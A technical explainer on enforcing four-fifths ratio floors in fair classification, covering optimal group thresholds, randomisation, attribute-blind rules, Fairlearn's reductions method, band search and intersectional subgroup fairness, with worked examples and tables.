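Under the four-fifths floor, 17 people in A lose a positive decision and 27 people in C gain one. The error rate rises from 27.28% to 27.31%, which is less than one extra mistake among 3,000 applicants. The increase is small because all 44 people whose decisions changed had a probability of a positive label close to 0.5. Rejecting someone whose probability is 0.51, for example, adds 0.02 expected errors. Changing both groups' rates also adds less error than changing one, since raising C alone to 40% would add 0.04 points and lowering A alone to 45% would add 0.08.

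At a floor of 0.95, group B also falls short and gets its own multiplier. A's threshold must then rise by 0.95 times the combined drop in the thresholds of the two groups that fall short.

A floor can reduce accuracy much more on real data than in this example, where the groups have similar distributions and many people are near 0.5. When few people are near the threshold, the classifier has to reverse decisions that were probably correct, so it loses more accuracy.

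### Why a floor and a cap shift the thresholds differently

The factor τ in the threshold formula multiplies only the second sum. Raising C's rate by one point brings C one point closer to the rate it has to reach, but lowering A's rate by one point lowers that required rate by only 0.8 points. Rejecting someone from the best group therefore helps only τ times as much as accepting someone from the lowest group, so the classifier stops rejecting members of A sooner. In the solution with a floor of 0.8, the last person rejected from A adds 0.033 expected errors, which is 0.8 of the 0.042 added by the last person accepted from C.

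Lipton and colleagues turned this into a procedure for two groups, a better-off group a and a worse-off group b with n_a and n_b members. It starts from a threshold of 0.5 for everyone and gives a score to each decision that could be reversed. The score is the reduction in the shortfall from the floor, divided by the accuracy lost:

- 1 / (n_b(1 − 2η)) for accepting a rejected member of group b;
- τ / (n_a(2η − 1)) for rejecting an accepted member of group a.

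The program reverses decisions in order of score, from the highest down, until the classifier meets the floor. Reversing one decision doesn't change the other scores, so this order gives the best overall result. The score at which the program stops corresponds to the multiplier, and solving for η gives the group thresholds above.

Under an additive cap, a point off the best group's rate is worth exactly as much as a point on the lowest group's, so the τ in the threshold formula becomes 1. For two groups the thresholds are 1/2 + λ/(2p_a) and 1/2 − λ/(2p_b), the form in which Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, state them. Multiplying each group's shift by its population share and adding up gives zero. Under a floor, the same sum is

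−(1 − τ)/2 · Σ μ_ij,

which is negative whenever the floor is below 1 and changes anything. The weighted thresholds fall on balance, which favours acceptance. This doesn't guarantee that more people get a positive decision, because that also depends on how many people are near each threshold. In the example, the floor adds ten acceptances and the cap adds five.

A 10-point cap on the gap narrowly fails to satisfy the four-fifths rule here. A floor of 0.8 allows a 10-point gap when the best group's rate is 50%, but meeting the cap lowers A's rate to 48.2%, where the floor allows only 9.6 points. A 9.6-point cap would produce almost the same classifier as the floor, with almost the same loss of accuracy, but finding that number requires solving the problem first. The asymmetry between rejections and acceptances grows as the floor gets looser. With τ = 0.5, a rejection in the best group counts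 half as much toward meeting the floor as an acceptance in the lowest group, and a cap would choose noticeably different people.

### The floor as a weighted guessing error

Feldman and colleagues had treated each decision as a guess about the person's group and derived a test for disparate impact that depended on the minority's positive rate. Menon and Williamson removed this dependence by weighting the two kinds of wrong guess. The guess is wrong for a share r_b of group b and a share 1 − r_a of group a, and the floor r_b ≥ τ·r_a is the same condition as

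r_b + τ·(1 − r_a) ≥ τ.

A cap on the gap weights the two errors equally, but a floor counts errors about group a only τ times as much, which is the same asymmetry in a different form. The 2017 preprint *The cost of fairness in classification* trained models of varying quality on the German credit data and checked whether this test agreed with the 0.8 rule. The two always agreed, which follows from the algebra.

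The weighted form also gives an exact version of the certificate that Feldman and colleagues wanted. Every classifier satisfies the floor if and only if no kind of applicant is more than 1/τ times as common in one group as in the other. If some kind exceeds that limit, a classifier that accepts only those applicants violates the floor. For the four-fifths rule the limit is 1.25 times, and few data sets with many features are likely to meet it.

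Menon and Williamson also defined a two-sided measure, which applies the floor to refusal rates as well, so that a classifier cannot pass while its exact opposite fails. This differs from applying the floor in both directions between groups. If a classifier accepts 20% of group b and nobody from group a, the ratio r_b/r_a is infinite and the refusal rates are 80% and 100%, so it passes a two-sided floor of 0.8. But its min-ratio is 0, so it fails the pairwise form, which requires both r_b ≥ τ·r_a and r_a ≥ τ·r_b.

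### How the cost grows with the floor

A floor doesn't reduce accuracy until it exceeds the min-ratio of the most accurate classifier, which is 0.72 in the three-group example. Beyond that point, the extra error is the sum of |2η − 1| over all reversed decisions. Menon and Williamson describe this in terms of alignment. If the features that predict the label also predict the group, the floor forces the classifier to reverse many confident decisions. Otherwise the floor may have no effect.

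Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that, for measures such as the additive gap, the lowest possible error is a convex function of the limit, so each further tightening of the same size raises the error by at least as much as the one before. In the table above, the error added by a ratio floor also grows this way. But Menon and Williamson warned in *The cost of fairness in classification* that their convexity proof doesn't apply to the ratio, and a small example shows that convexity can fail there.

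Let A and C be the same size. Half of A's members have a probability of 0.6 and the rest have 0. A fifth of C's members have a probability of 1 and the rest have 0. The most accurate classifier accepts 50% of A and 20% of C, a ratio of 0.4, and is wrong about 10% of people. Accepting anyone else from C would add one error, while rejecting a member of A with a probability of 0.6 adds only 0.2 expected errors. The most accurate way to meet any floor τ above 0.4 is therefore to lower A's rate to 0.2/τ and keep C's at 20%.

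| Floor | A's rate | C's rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 50% | 20% | 10.0% |
| 0.6 | 33.3% | 20% | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 13.0% |

The first step, from 0.4 to 0.6, lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, and the last lowers it by 0.5, so an organisation that stops at 0.8 to preserve accuracy would gain very little here. The example is also purely levelling down, since no member of C gains anything. The factor τ makes levelling down less attractive than under a cap, but doesn't rule it out.

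### When the classifier has to toss a coin

In that example, a floor of 0.8 requires the classifier to accept 25% of A, but it cannot distinguish between the 50% with a probability of 0.6. The optimal classifier accepts each of them with probability one half. Without randomisation, the best classifier that meets the floor rejects everybody in both groups, which raises the error from 12.5% to 25%.

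The optimal threshold for A is exactly 0.6, where the error saved by accepting someone equals the penalty from the constraint. The multipliers therefore don't determine how many people at the threshold to accept, and that number has to be set from the floor. Menon and Williamson made this point in their preprint. Celis and colleagues overlooked it in a theorem stating that some deterministic threshold rule is always optimal, which is true only if no large set of people is exactly at the boundary. Zeng and colleagues give the general form, in which the classifier randomises at the boundary with suitably chosen probabilities. For additive caps, *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) states that randomisation is unnecessary when the probabilities being thresholded have a density, meaning that they are spread out with no clumps.

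Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that group thresholds, with possible randomisation at the threshold, remain optimal under a broad class of constraints that require exact equality. Alabdulmohsin uses an example to show that randomisation can be necessary. The probability of a positive label is 0 for half the population, 1/2 for a third and 1 for a sixth. The protected group consists of half the people with probability 0 and everyone with probability 1/2. The solution accepts everyone with probability 1, rejects everyone with probability 0 and accepts the rest at random. Alabdulmohsin mistakenly gives their chance of acceptance as 1/2. That would produce a positive rate of 29% in the protected group and 40% among everyone else, a ratio of 0.71, which fails even the four-fifths rule. Equal rates require a chance of 0.7.

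Scores from a model with many numerical features rarely tie, so a deterministic threshold usually comes close enough. Ties are common when a model sorts people into a few grades, as a small decision tree does. An organisation that doesn't want to decide by lottery can then use finer grades, or accept a ratio somewhat above the floor and lose some accuracy.

### Several attributes, and a different reference

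Yang and colleagues extended the two-group result to any number of groups, including groups defined by several attributes at once. If a floor covers every combination of race and sex, each combination has its own threshold. If there is one floor for race and another for sex, each attribute has its own multipliers, and a person's threshold is the starting point plus one shift for race and one for sex. For example, if the race floor lowers the threshold by 0.02 for Black applicants and raises it by 0.01 for white applicants, while the sex floor lowers it by 0.03 for women and raises it by 0.02 for men, then a starting point of 0.5 gives thresholds of 0.45 for Black women, 0.48 for white women, 0.50 for Black men and 0.53 for white men. Two separate floors leave less freedom to adjust the thresholds than a floor covering all four combinations, which lets each threshold vary independently.

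Using the whole population as the reference, as they do, changes which groups are made worse off. Every group contributes to the population's rate, so a multiplier on C raises every group's threshold by the same amount and then lowers C's by more. In the three-group example, a floor of 0.9 against the population's positive rate puts the threshold at 0.509 for A and B and at 0.479 for C. Group B's rate falls from 42% to 41%, although B was not the best group. A best-group floor of 0.8 leaves B's rate unchanged. The population floor looks stricter, but it gives a min-ratio of 0.786, slightly below the 0.8 that the best-group floor guarantees.

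### When the classifier can't see the group

Organisations often don't know a person's race or sex, or aren't allowed to use it when making a decision about them. An attribute-blind classifier may use the group in training but not in its decisions, so it can only estimate which group a person belongs to. Accepting someone who has a 70% chance of being in C and a 30% chance of being in A raises C's expected rate 70% as much as accepting a known member of C would, and A's 30% as much as accepting a known member of A would.

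The optimal rule follows from the same linear program. With g_i for the probability, given the person's features, that they belong to group i, the threshold is

t(x) = Σ_i g_i · t_i,

the average of the group thresholds weighted by the person's chances of belonging to each group. The multipliers inside t_i have to be larger than before, because a shift aimed at C now partly misses it. The probability η is also the one that someone who doesn't know the group would assign. Menon and Williamson derived this rule for two groups, and Yang and colleagues for many.

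For two groups, a person's threshold stays the same only when g_a equals p_a/(p_a + τ·p_b). With groups of equal size, this value is 50% under an additive cap and 56% under a floor of 0.8, so under a floor someone must be somewhat more likely to belong to the better-off group before the classifier makes acceptance harder for them. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson suggest finding this value by trial for a ratio constraint, but the formula gives it directly.

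Meeting a ratio floor can reduce accuracy much more when the classifier can't see group membership. Suppose there are only groups A and C, equal in size, with probabilities distributed as before. The classifier sees each person's probability and neighbourhood. At every probability level, 70% of A live in the north and 70% of C live in the south. Without a floor, the error rate is 27.0%. These are the best classifiers that meet a floor of 0.8.

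| What the classifier can use | Thresholds | A's rate | C's rate | Extra error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.517 for A, 0.479 for C | 48.3% | 38.7% | 0.04 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.517 in the north, 0.443 in the south | 50.5% | 40.4% | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.425, with an exception | 57.0% | 45.6% | 0.79 |

The floor reduces accuracy five times as much when the classifier uses neighbourhood as a rough substitute for group as when it uses group itself. It also hurts some members of C, the group it should help, by raising the threshold for those who live in the north. About 6 in every 1,000 members of C lose a positive decision, while 17 in every 1,000 members of A gain one because they live in the south.

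The exception in the last row is stranger. Only members of A have probabilities above 0.781, so a high probability reveals the group. The optimal blind classifier rejects everyone between 0.781 and 0.786, who are among the strongest applicants, yet accepts people at 0.43. An organisation would be unlikely to defend this rule in public, but training a sufficiently flexible model to meet a floor favours it.

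Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier without access to the group is never more accurate than the best group thresholds with the same positive rates, and matches their accuracy only if it makes the same decisions. It can't do better because a classifier that can see the group is free to ignore it. If the remaining features determine the group exactly, a powerful enough blind classifier can infer the group and apply group thresholds indirectly. Lipton and colleagues argue that this should be no less legally suspect than using the group openly. They add that developers have an incentive to include features that predict the group but not the outcome, because these let a blind classifier meet the floor with less loss of accuracy.

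They demonstrated the in-between case with invented hiring data, in which past hiring had depended only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women generally had longer hair. The covariance method of Zafar and colleagues brought men's and women's hiring rates close to equal by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men with too little experience.

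The same thing happened, on a smaller scale, with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme at an American university. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other features predicted gender only a little better than chance. The covariance method changed 43 test applicants from admission to rejection, and 5 of them were women whose applications resembled those of men. Without a constraint, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The covariance method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% when accuracy fell by less than one more percentage point.

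They repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The table gives the protected group's positive rate as a percentage of the other group's. They chose the group thresholds so that their classifier's accuracy matched that of the covariance method.

| Data set | No constraint | Covariance method | Group thresholds | Accuracy without constraint | Accuracy of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
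| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% | 85% | 85% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Credit default | 88% | 85% | 100% | 82% | 74% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% | 87% | 86% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% | 80% | 79% |

Group thresholds did much better than the covariance method on four of the five datasets. On the marketing data, both methods reached equal rates. The results don't isolate the effect of blindness, because the covariance method is also a surrogate that may miss the best blind classifier. On the credit data, the covariance method lost eight points of accuracy and made the ratio worse, which the optimal blind rule could not do. A better blind method would therefore remove some of the advantage of group thresholds.

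One such method follows from the formula for t(x). Menon and Williamson fitted one logistic regression to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combined the two predictions into a threshold for each person. Changing the strength of the constraint requires no retraining. Under a cap on the additive gap, this method did slightly better than the covariance method on the German credit data when the cap was tight. On artificial data with curved boundaries, it did slightly worse at first, and slightly better once both methods used quadratic features. The second regression makes explicit that a blind classifier under any such constraint predicts each person's group and sets their threshold accordingly.

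## From 2018: enforcing a floor over several groups at once

The formula for the most accurate classifier doesn't specify how much weight to give each constraint. With two groups, a developer can raise a single weight until the classifier just meets the floor. With ten groups there are 90 pairwise weights, and raising one may push another pair of groups below the floor. Even with only one adjustment per group, trial and error soon becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. Yang and colleagues searched a grid of values in their experiments, which had at most four groups. With 21 values per group, a grid has about 194,000 combinations for four groups and 17 trillion for ten.

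In 2018, two teams of computer scientists published more systematic methods that learn from real data and don't require knowing the true probabilities. One method searches through ranges of permitted positive rates, and the other retrains an ordinary classifier many times.

### Searching band by band

Celis and colleagues turn the floor into a series of easier problems. If every group's positive rate has to lie between 38% and 48.75%, the lowest rate is at least 0.78 of the highest, and nobody needs to compare one group with another. Since the right range isn't known in advance, they try many:

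1. Estimate from the training data how likely each kind of person is to have a positive label and to belong to each group. They used Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats every feature as a separate bell curve.
2. Choose a small step ε and cut the range from 0 to τ, where the lowest positive rate may lie, into ⌈τ/ε⌉ steps (the brackets mean rounding up).
3. For each step i, find the most accurate classifier whose group rates all lie in a band from (i − 1)·ε to i·ε/τ.
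4. Keep whichever of these classifiers has the lowest estimated error.

With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01 there are 80 problems to solve. In the three-group example, the most accurate classifier under a floor of 0.8 had positive rates of 48.3%, 42.0% and 38.7%. Its lowest rate is between 38% and 39%, so the classifier falls in band 39, which runs from 38% to 0.39/0.8, or 48.75%. Every classifier that meets the floor falls in some band, because if its lowest rate is below i·ε, its highest rate is below i·ε/τ. The search therefore never returns a classifier with a higher estimated error than the best one that meets the floor.

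The method may return a classifier that falls slightly short of the floor, because each band is a little wider than the floor allows. The lower limit of band i is τ·(i − 1)/i of the upper limit, which is 0.78 for band 39. In the example, the most accurate classifier in that band accepts 48.75% of A and 38% of C, which are the band's upper and lower limits. It adds 0.02 points of error instead of 0.03, and no other band does better, so the method returns it with a min-ratio of 0.78.

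The shortfall is much larger when positive decisions are rare. Band 2 runs from 1% to 2.5%, which permits a ratio of 0.4, and band 1 starts at zero, so it permits any ratio. A smaller ε helps but adds more problems to solve. Bands whose limits grow by a fixed percentage would be better. If the limits start at a rate of 0.1% and grow by 2.5% each time, 271 bands keep the ratio at 0.78 or more at all rates above 0.1%.

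Estimating the distribution adds two more errors. Let κ be twice the largest mistake that the estimate makes about any group's rate under any classifier. Let d be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the estimated and true distributions give to the same event. Celis and colleagues prove that their classifier satisfies

lowest rate ≥ τ · highest rate − ε − κ,

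and that its error is at most 2d above that of the best classifier under a stricter condition, in which the lowest rate is at least τ times the highest plus κ.

If the estimate is never off by more than one point, κ is 0.02. When the highest rate is 50%, the lowest is then at least 37%, a ratio of 0.74. When the highest rate is 5%, the lowest is guaranteed only to be at least 1%, a ratio of 0.2. The accuracy guarantee also weakens, because it is a comparison with classifiers that meet the stricter condition, and those must accept at least 10% of every group. That comparison is of little use to a lender that approves 5% of applicants.

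### When one problem is enough

The bands aren't necessary for positive rates. In an appendix, Celis and colleagues put the pairwise inequalities directly into a convex problem, with one Lagrange multiplier for each ordered pair of groups. This version has no ε and requires solving one problem instead of 80. They recommend the bands when there are many groups, because each band problem has only one multiplier per group, while the pairwise version has 870 multipliers for 30 groups.

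A small change removes most of that disadvantage. A classifier meets the floor exactly when some number u exists such that

τ·u ≤ r_i ≤ u for every group i.

The floor holds exactly when some number u exists such that every group's positive rate is at most u and at least τ·u. If the floor holds, u can be the highest rate. Conversely, if such a u exists, the lowest rate is at least τ·u, and so at least τ times the highest rate. An optimisation program can treat u as one more unknown, and both inequalities stay linear. Each group needs two inequalities, so thirty groups need 60.

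The bands become useful for other measures, such as the false discovery rate, the share of a group's positive decisions that turn out to be wrong. Write F_i for the share of group i that the classifier wrongly accepts, so that the false discovery rate is F_i/r_i. A floor on the ratio of these rates multiplies out to

F_i · r_j ≥ τ · F_j · r_i,

which contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear. The shared ceiling doesn't help either, because u·r_i is also a product. But if the developer fixes the limits in advance, a condition such as F_i ≥ 0.38·r_i is linear again. The bands are in effect a search over fixed values of u.

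The search by Celis and colleagues solves one problem for every combination of bands. At ε = 0.01, separate floors of 0.8 for race and sex take 6,400 problems, and a third floor raises that to 512,000. The pairwise version for positive rates still takes one problem, which has 22 inequalities for five racial groups and two sexes, or 90 if a single floor covers all ten combinations.

### What the band method achieved on census data

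Celis and colleagues tested the method on 45,222 census records, with men and women as the groups, ε = 0.01 and five random splits into training and test data. Except for the unconstrained classifier, the table gives averages for settings that reached a positive-rate ratio of at least 0.8.

| Method | Accuracy | Ratio of positive rates | Ratio of false discovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
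| Floor on positive rates | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Covariance method | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Floors on both | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The method reached higher ratios of positive rates than any of the alternatives, but its accuracy was 77%, only about two points higher than rejecting everybody would get. Celis and colleagues blame the naive Bayes estimate, which is plausible because their classifier was already less accurate than some of the alternatives without any constraint (83% against 85%). The covariance method was two points more accurate at a somewhat lower ratio, so the table doesn't show which is better at the same floor. The reported standard deviation of the covariance method's accuracy, 0.28, is probably a misprint, because five runs that average 0.79 and never exceed 0.85 can't vary by that much.

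Enforcing both floors made the classifier wrong more often than right. One explanation is that accepting everybody nearly meets both floors. The positive rates would be equal, and because about 30% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, the false discovery rates would be 70% and 89%, a ratio of 0.79. Enforcing both floors may therefore push the classifier toward accepting everybody, which is only about 25% accurate.

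On 1,000 German credit records, the ratio of positive rates on the test data met almost every floor they set. On COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, the method never got the ratio of false discovery rates above about 0.80, while a competing method reached 0.98. They attribute the low ratio to the bell curves fitting the data poorly, which is the error κ measures.

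All three experiments compared two groups, men and women in the census and credit data and Black and white defendants in COMPAS. They therefore don't show how the method performs with many groups, which is where it differs most from earlier methods. With two groups, the pairwise version has only two inequalities.

### Retraining an ordinary classifier

A different method, from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), avoids estimating the distribution. It uses any existing training program that accepts a weight for each person, such as one for decision trees or logistic regression. The method encodes the constraint entirely in the weights and labels, so the program itself doesn't need to change.

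To see how, take the pairwise floor with a price μ_ij on each inequality r_i ≥ τ·r_j. Let y be a person's label, 1 or 0, and p_i their group's share of the population. Accepting this person instead of rejecting them changes the total of errors and penalties in proportion to

(1 − 2y) − (Σ_j μ_ij − τ·Σ_j μ_ji) / p_i.

The program labels the person 1 if the result is negative and 0 otherwise. The person's weight is the absolute value of the result.

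In the three-group example, a Lagrange multiplier of 0.014 on the inequality between C and A is just enough to meet the floor. The program then weights members of C by 1.042 if their label is positive and 0.958 if it is negative. For A the weights are 0.966 and 1.034. A perfect learner that sees the group would accept a member of C when η·1.042 exceeds (1 − η)·0.958, that is, when η is above 0.479. This is C's optimal threshold from the earlier solution, and A's weights reproduce its threshold of 0.517. If the multiplier went above 1/3, the weight for C's negative labels would become negative, and the program would relabel those people as positive.

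Like Cotter and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues find the prices by treating training as a two-player game. A round goes as follows:

1. Calculate everyone's weight and label from the current prices, which start out equal, and run the training program.
2. Measure by how much the new classifier violates each constraint, and add that amount, times a step size, to a running score for the constraint.
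3. Set each price in proportion to e raised to the constraint's score, with a limit B on the sum of all prices.
4. Stop if neither a different classifier nor different prices would change the total by more than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise start another round.

Because the scores go into an exponent, the penalty for violating a constraint grows quickly if one classifier after another violates it, and shrinks if they satisfy it with room to spare. The final result is a mixture of the classifiers from all rounds, and the program picks one at random for each decision. To make a decision, the program doesn't need to know the person's group unless group membership is one of the features.

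The proof assumes that the training program finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which few programs do. Logistic regression, for example, minimises a smooth surrogate for the error, so the loss still uses a surrogate even though this method removes it from the constraint.

The method accepts any constraint that is linear in averages over fixed sets of people. A group's positive rate is such an average, so a ratio floor qualifies, whether it compares groups pairwise or uses any other reference. False discovery rates don't qualify, because they are averages over the people the classifier accepts, and that set changes with the classifier. Celis and colleagues present their bands as a way around this limit.

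### Which rate Fairlearn's ratio bound uses

The best-known implementation of the method is in Fairlearn, where a user passes a training program and a constraint such as `DemographicParity(ratio_bound=0.8)` to a class called `ExponentiatedGradient`. According to the reference page for the class behind these constraints, the bound compares each group's rate with the overall rate, although one section of the manual says that users typically limit the difference or ratio between the largest and smallest group values. A worked example in the manual also uses the overall rate. Two groups have rates of 60% and 20%, the overall rate is 40%, and with a bound of 0.9 the first group's violation is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14.

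A bound of r therefore guarantees a min-ratio of only r². In the three-group example, a bound of 0.8 changes nothing. The overall rate is 42.7%, so the bound permits rates from 34.1% to 53.3%. The original rates of 50%, 42% and 36% all fall within that range, although their min-ratio is only 0.72. This weakness comes from how Fairlearn implements the method, not from the method itself, since Agarwal and colleagues' general form also covers pairwise comparisons.

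Two other settings can allow a lower min-ratio than users expect. An optional slack loosens each inequality by a fixed amount. With a bound of 0.9, a slack of 0.01 and an overall rate of 2%, group rates can range from 0.8% to 3.3%, a ratio of 0.24. If the user sets no bound, the program keeps each group within one percentage point of the overall rate. This guarantees a min-ratio of at least 0.96 at an overall rate of 50%, but allows 0.33 at 2%. The safest procedure is to train with several bounds, measure each result's min-ratio on separate data and choose among those that meet the required floor.

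Other versions follow Fairlearn's design. The comments in Microsoft's .NET translation, *Reductions\UtilityParity.cs*, also describe a comparison with the overall average. The AIF360 toolkit includes the method as well. Its demonstration notebook, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, applies the method to sex and race and offers constraints on positive rates and several kinds of error.

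Fairlearn also lets a user apply a constraint separately within strata, such as income levels or university departments. A classifier can meet a floor within every stratum and still miss the same floor on overall rates. Suppose one department accepts 60% of both its male and female applicants, and another accepts 20% of both. If 80% of men apply to the first department and 80% of women to the second, men's overall rate is 52% and women's is 28%, a ratio of 0.54. Fairlearn's manual cites the real case of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men had the higher overall rate but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women and six showed a bias against men. The manual also warns that a stratum such as income may itself reflect past discrimination.

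### From the training data to new people

Both methods can only check the floor on the data they have. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by loosening each constraint by a margin for sampling error. How large the margin should be depends mainly on the smallest group. For a single classifier chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees with 95% probability that a group's measured rate is within

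√( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

of its true rate, where n is the number of group members in the data. For n = 10,000 this is 1.4 points, and for n = 200 it is 9.6 points.

Training makes the problem worse, because the program picks a classifier after seeing the data and may pick one that meets the floor on that data by luck. If it chooses among N classifiers, the 2 in the formula becomes 2N. For a million classifiers, the margins grow to 3 points for a group of 10,000 and 21 points for a group of 200.

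The strength of Celis and colleagues' guarantee depends on these margins. If the estimated distribution is the training sample, κ is twice the margin. With 10,000 people in the smallest group and a highest rate of 50%, the guaranteed ratio is about 0.66. With 200 people, the guaranteed lowest rate is below zero, so there is no guarantee. Bounds like this are worst cases, and classifiers usually do better, but Cotter and colleagues' network missed its limit by 8.5 points on a small validation set.

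### Adjusting a finished model

An organisation that already has a trained model may prefer to adjust the model's decisions. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, do this for any number of groups and several fairness criteria at once. For each group, they trace how the true and false positive rates change together as the threshold moves. The true positive rate is the share of people with positive labels whom the model accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of people with negative labels whom it accepts. Choosing at random between two thresholds can give any pair of rates on the line between the two thresholds' pairs, so the reachable pairs form a convex region.

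A group's positive rate is the average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by its shares of positive and negative labels. Jiang and Dobriban can therefore use a linear program with two unknowns per group to choose the best reachable point for every group. They then reach these points with the mixture of thresholds that changes the fewest original decisions.

Their constraints cap additive gaps rather than setting ratio floors. Every group's value must lie within half the permitted gap of a common centre, and for positive rates the centre is a variable in the program. For measures such as the false discovery rate, they fix the centre and search over a grid, much as Celis and colleagues search over bands. Replacing the centre and its margins with the limits τ·u and u would be enough to turn the cap on positive rates into a floor, and the program would remain linear.

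On COMPAS and on a data set of American incomes, their method kept gaps in positive rates, error rates and predictive value within set limits all at once, and lost little accuracy beyond what the criteria themselves require. It did better than the method of Celis and colleagues, which they found to be sensitive to noise because it relies on estimated probabilities. Their method uses each applicant's group as an input, which rules it out for American employment tests.

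*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends both the retraining method and the adjustment of finished models to decisions with more than two outcomes. It also uses additive caps, limiting the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate for every outcome. Five outcomes and ten groups make 100 inequalities. A ratio floor would fit the same linear form, but with many outcomes some are bound to be rare, and ratios are hard to estimate for rare outcomes.

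### Overlapping groups

Everyone belongs to a race, a sex and an age group at once, and a classifier that meets a floor for each attribute may still fail it for their combinations. Foulds and colleagues extended the four-fifths rule to combinations in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018). Their measure, differential fairness, is the smallest ε for which

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group i) / P(outcome | group j) ≤ e^ε

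holds for every outcome and every pair of groups, where a group is a full combination such as Black women over 40. Zero means equal rates. This ε has nothing to do with the step size above.

For positive decisions alone, the condition is the same as a floor of τ = e^(−ε), so a four-fifths floor means ε = −ln 0.8, or 0.223. But differential fairness also covers refusals, which makes it stricter. Positive rates of 90% and 75% pass the four-fifths rule, but the refusal rates, 10% and 25%, give ε = ln 2.5, or 0.92. Setting ε to 0.223 therefore applies the four-fifths floor to both positive and refusal rates, which keeps the positive rates of any two groups within about 11 percentage points of each other.

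The name comes from differential privacy, which gives a similar guarantee. Learning only the decision about a person changes the odds that they belong to one group rather than another by at most a factor of e^ε, which is 1.25 at ε = 0.223.

The guarantee for combinations of attributes also holds for each attribute alone, as it does for a floor on positive rates. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019), by Morina and colleagues, extends the measure and this property to true and false positive rates. For positive rates, the worst-case ratio that Ghosh and colleagues proposed in 2021 is the min-ratio over all the subgroups. It equals e^(−ε) when ε is computed from positive decisions only.

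Both measures give a subgroup of ten people the same influence as one of ten thousand. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) contrasts this with subgroup fairness, which Kearns and colleagues proposed the same year. Subgroup fairness multiplies each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population. If a subgroup makes up 1% of applicants and the classifier rejects all of them while accepting half of everyone else, the weighted gap is about half a percentage point, which a one-point limit would allow. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a third approach, from Molina and Loiseau, which keeps the expected number of people facing discrimination beyond ε below a chosen fraction δ of the population. With 10,000 applicants and δ = 0.01, the limit is 100 people. A few tiny subgroups therefore can't decide the result, but a developer has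 to accept that some people get no protection.

### Small subgroups and a noisy minimum

Each new attribute multiplies the number of groups, so the same people are split into smaller groups. The table assumes 10,000 applicants in groups of equal size and a classifier that treats every group identically. The last two columns give the min-ratio one would typically measure by chance, calculated from the expected spread between the highest and lowest rates for that number of groups.

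| Attributes | Groups | Pairwise inequalities | People per group | Typical min-ratio, true rate 50% | Typical min-ratio, true rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| and five racial groups | 10 | 90 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| and three age bands | 30 | 870 | 333 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| and disability | 60 | 3,540 | 167 | 0.70 | about 0.3 |

The true min-ratio is 1 in every row. With 60 groups, the measured one falls well short of 0.8 even when half of all applicants succeed. Real groups also differ in size, and the smallest ones produce the most extreme rates. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) identifies sparse data in small groups as a weakness of differential fairness. Differential fairness fails outright when a subgroup has no positive decisions, because the ratio is then zero and ε is infinite. A common remedy is to add one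 imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal to each group. A subgroup with no acceptances among five people then gets an estimated rate of 1/7, or 14%, though most of that estimate comes from the imaginary people.

Noise in the measured rates does more harm in training than in an audit. A program trained under a floor treats those rates as exact, so it sacrifices accuracy to help subgroups that fell below the floor only by chance in the training data, and the correction is of no use for new applicants.

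*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this fairness overfitting and proposes penalising only the part of a disparity that chance can't explain. It compares each subgroup's positive rate with that of everyone else and puts a confidence interval around the gap. The penalised amount, the "significant excess", is the distance from zero to the nearest point in the interval. If the gap is 10 points and the standard error is 4, the interval runs from about 2 to 18 and the excess is about 2 points. If the standard error is 6, the interval includes zero and there is no excess.

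The paper's training method, SAFER, approximates this measure with smooth functions. Its authors had to solve two problems in particular:

- The usual standard error collapses in tiny subgroups. If a classifier rejects all five members of a subgroup and accepts half of 10,000 other people, the estimated standard error is half a point, and the gap of 50 points seems to be 100 standard errors wide. SAFER uses a likelihood-ratio statistic instead, which compares how probable the counts are with and without a difference between the groups. Here it corresponds to about 2.6 standard errors.
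- A program can reduce such a penalty by making the estimate noisier instead of making the gap smaller. SAFER therefore holds the significance threshold fixed while it calculates each update.

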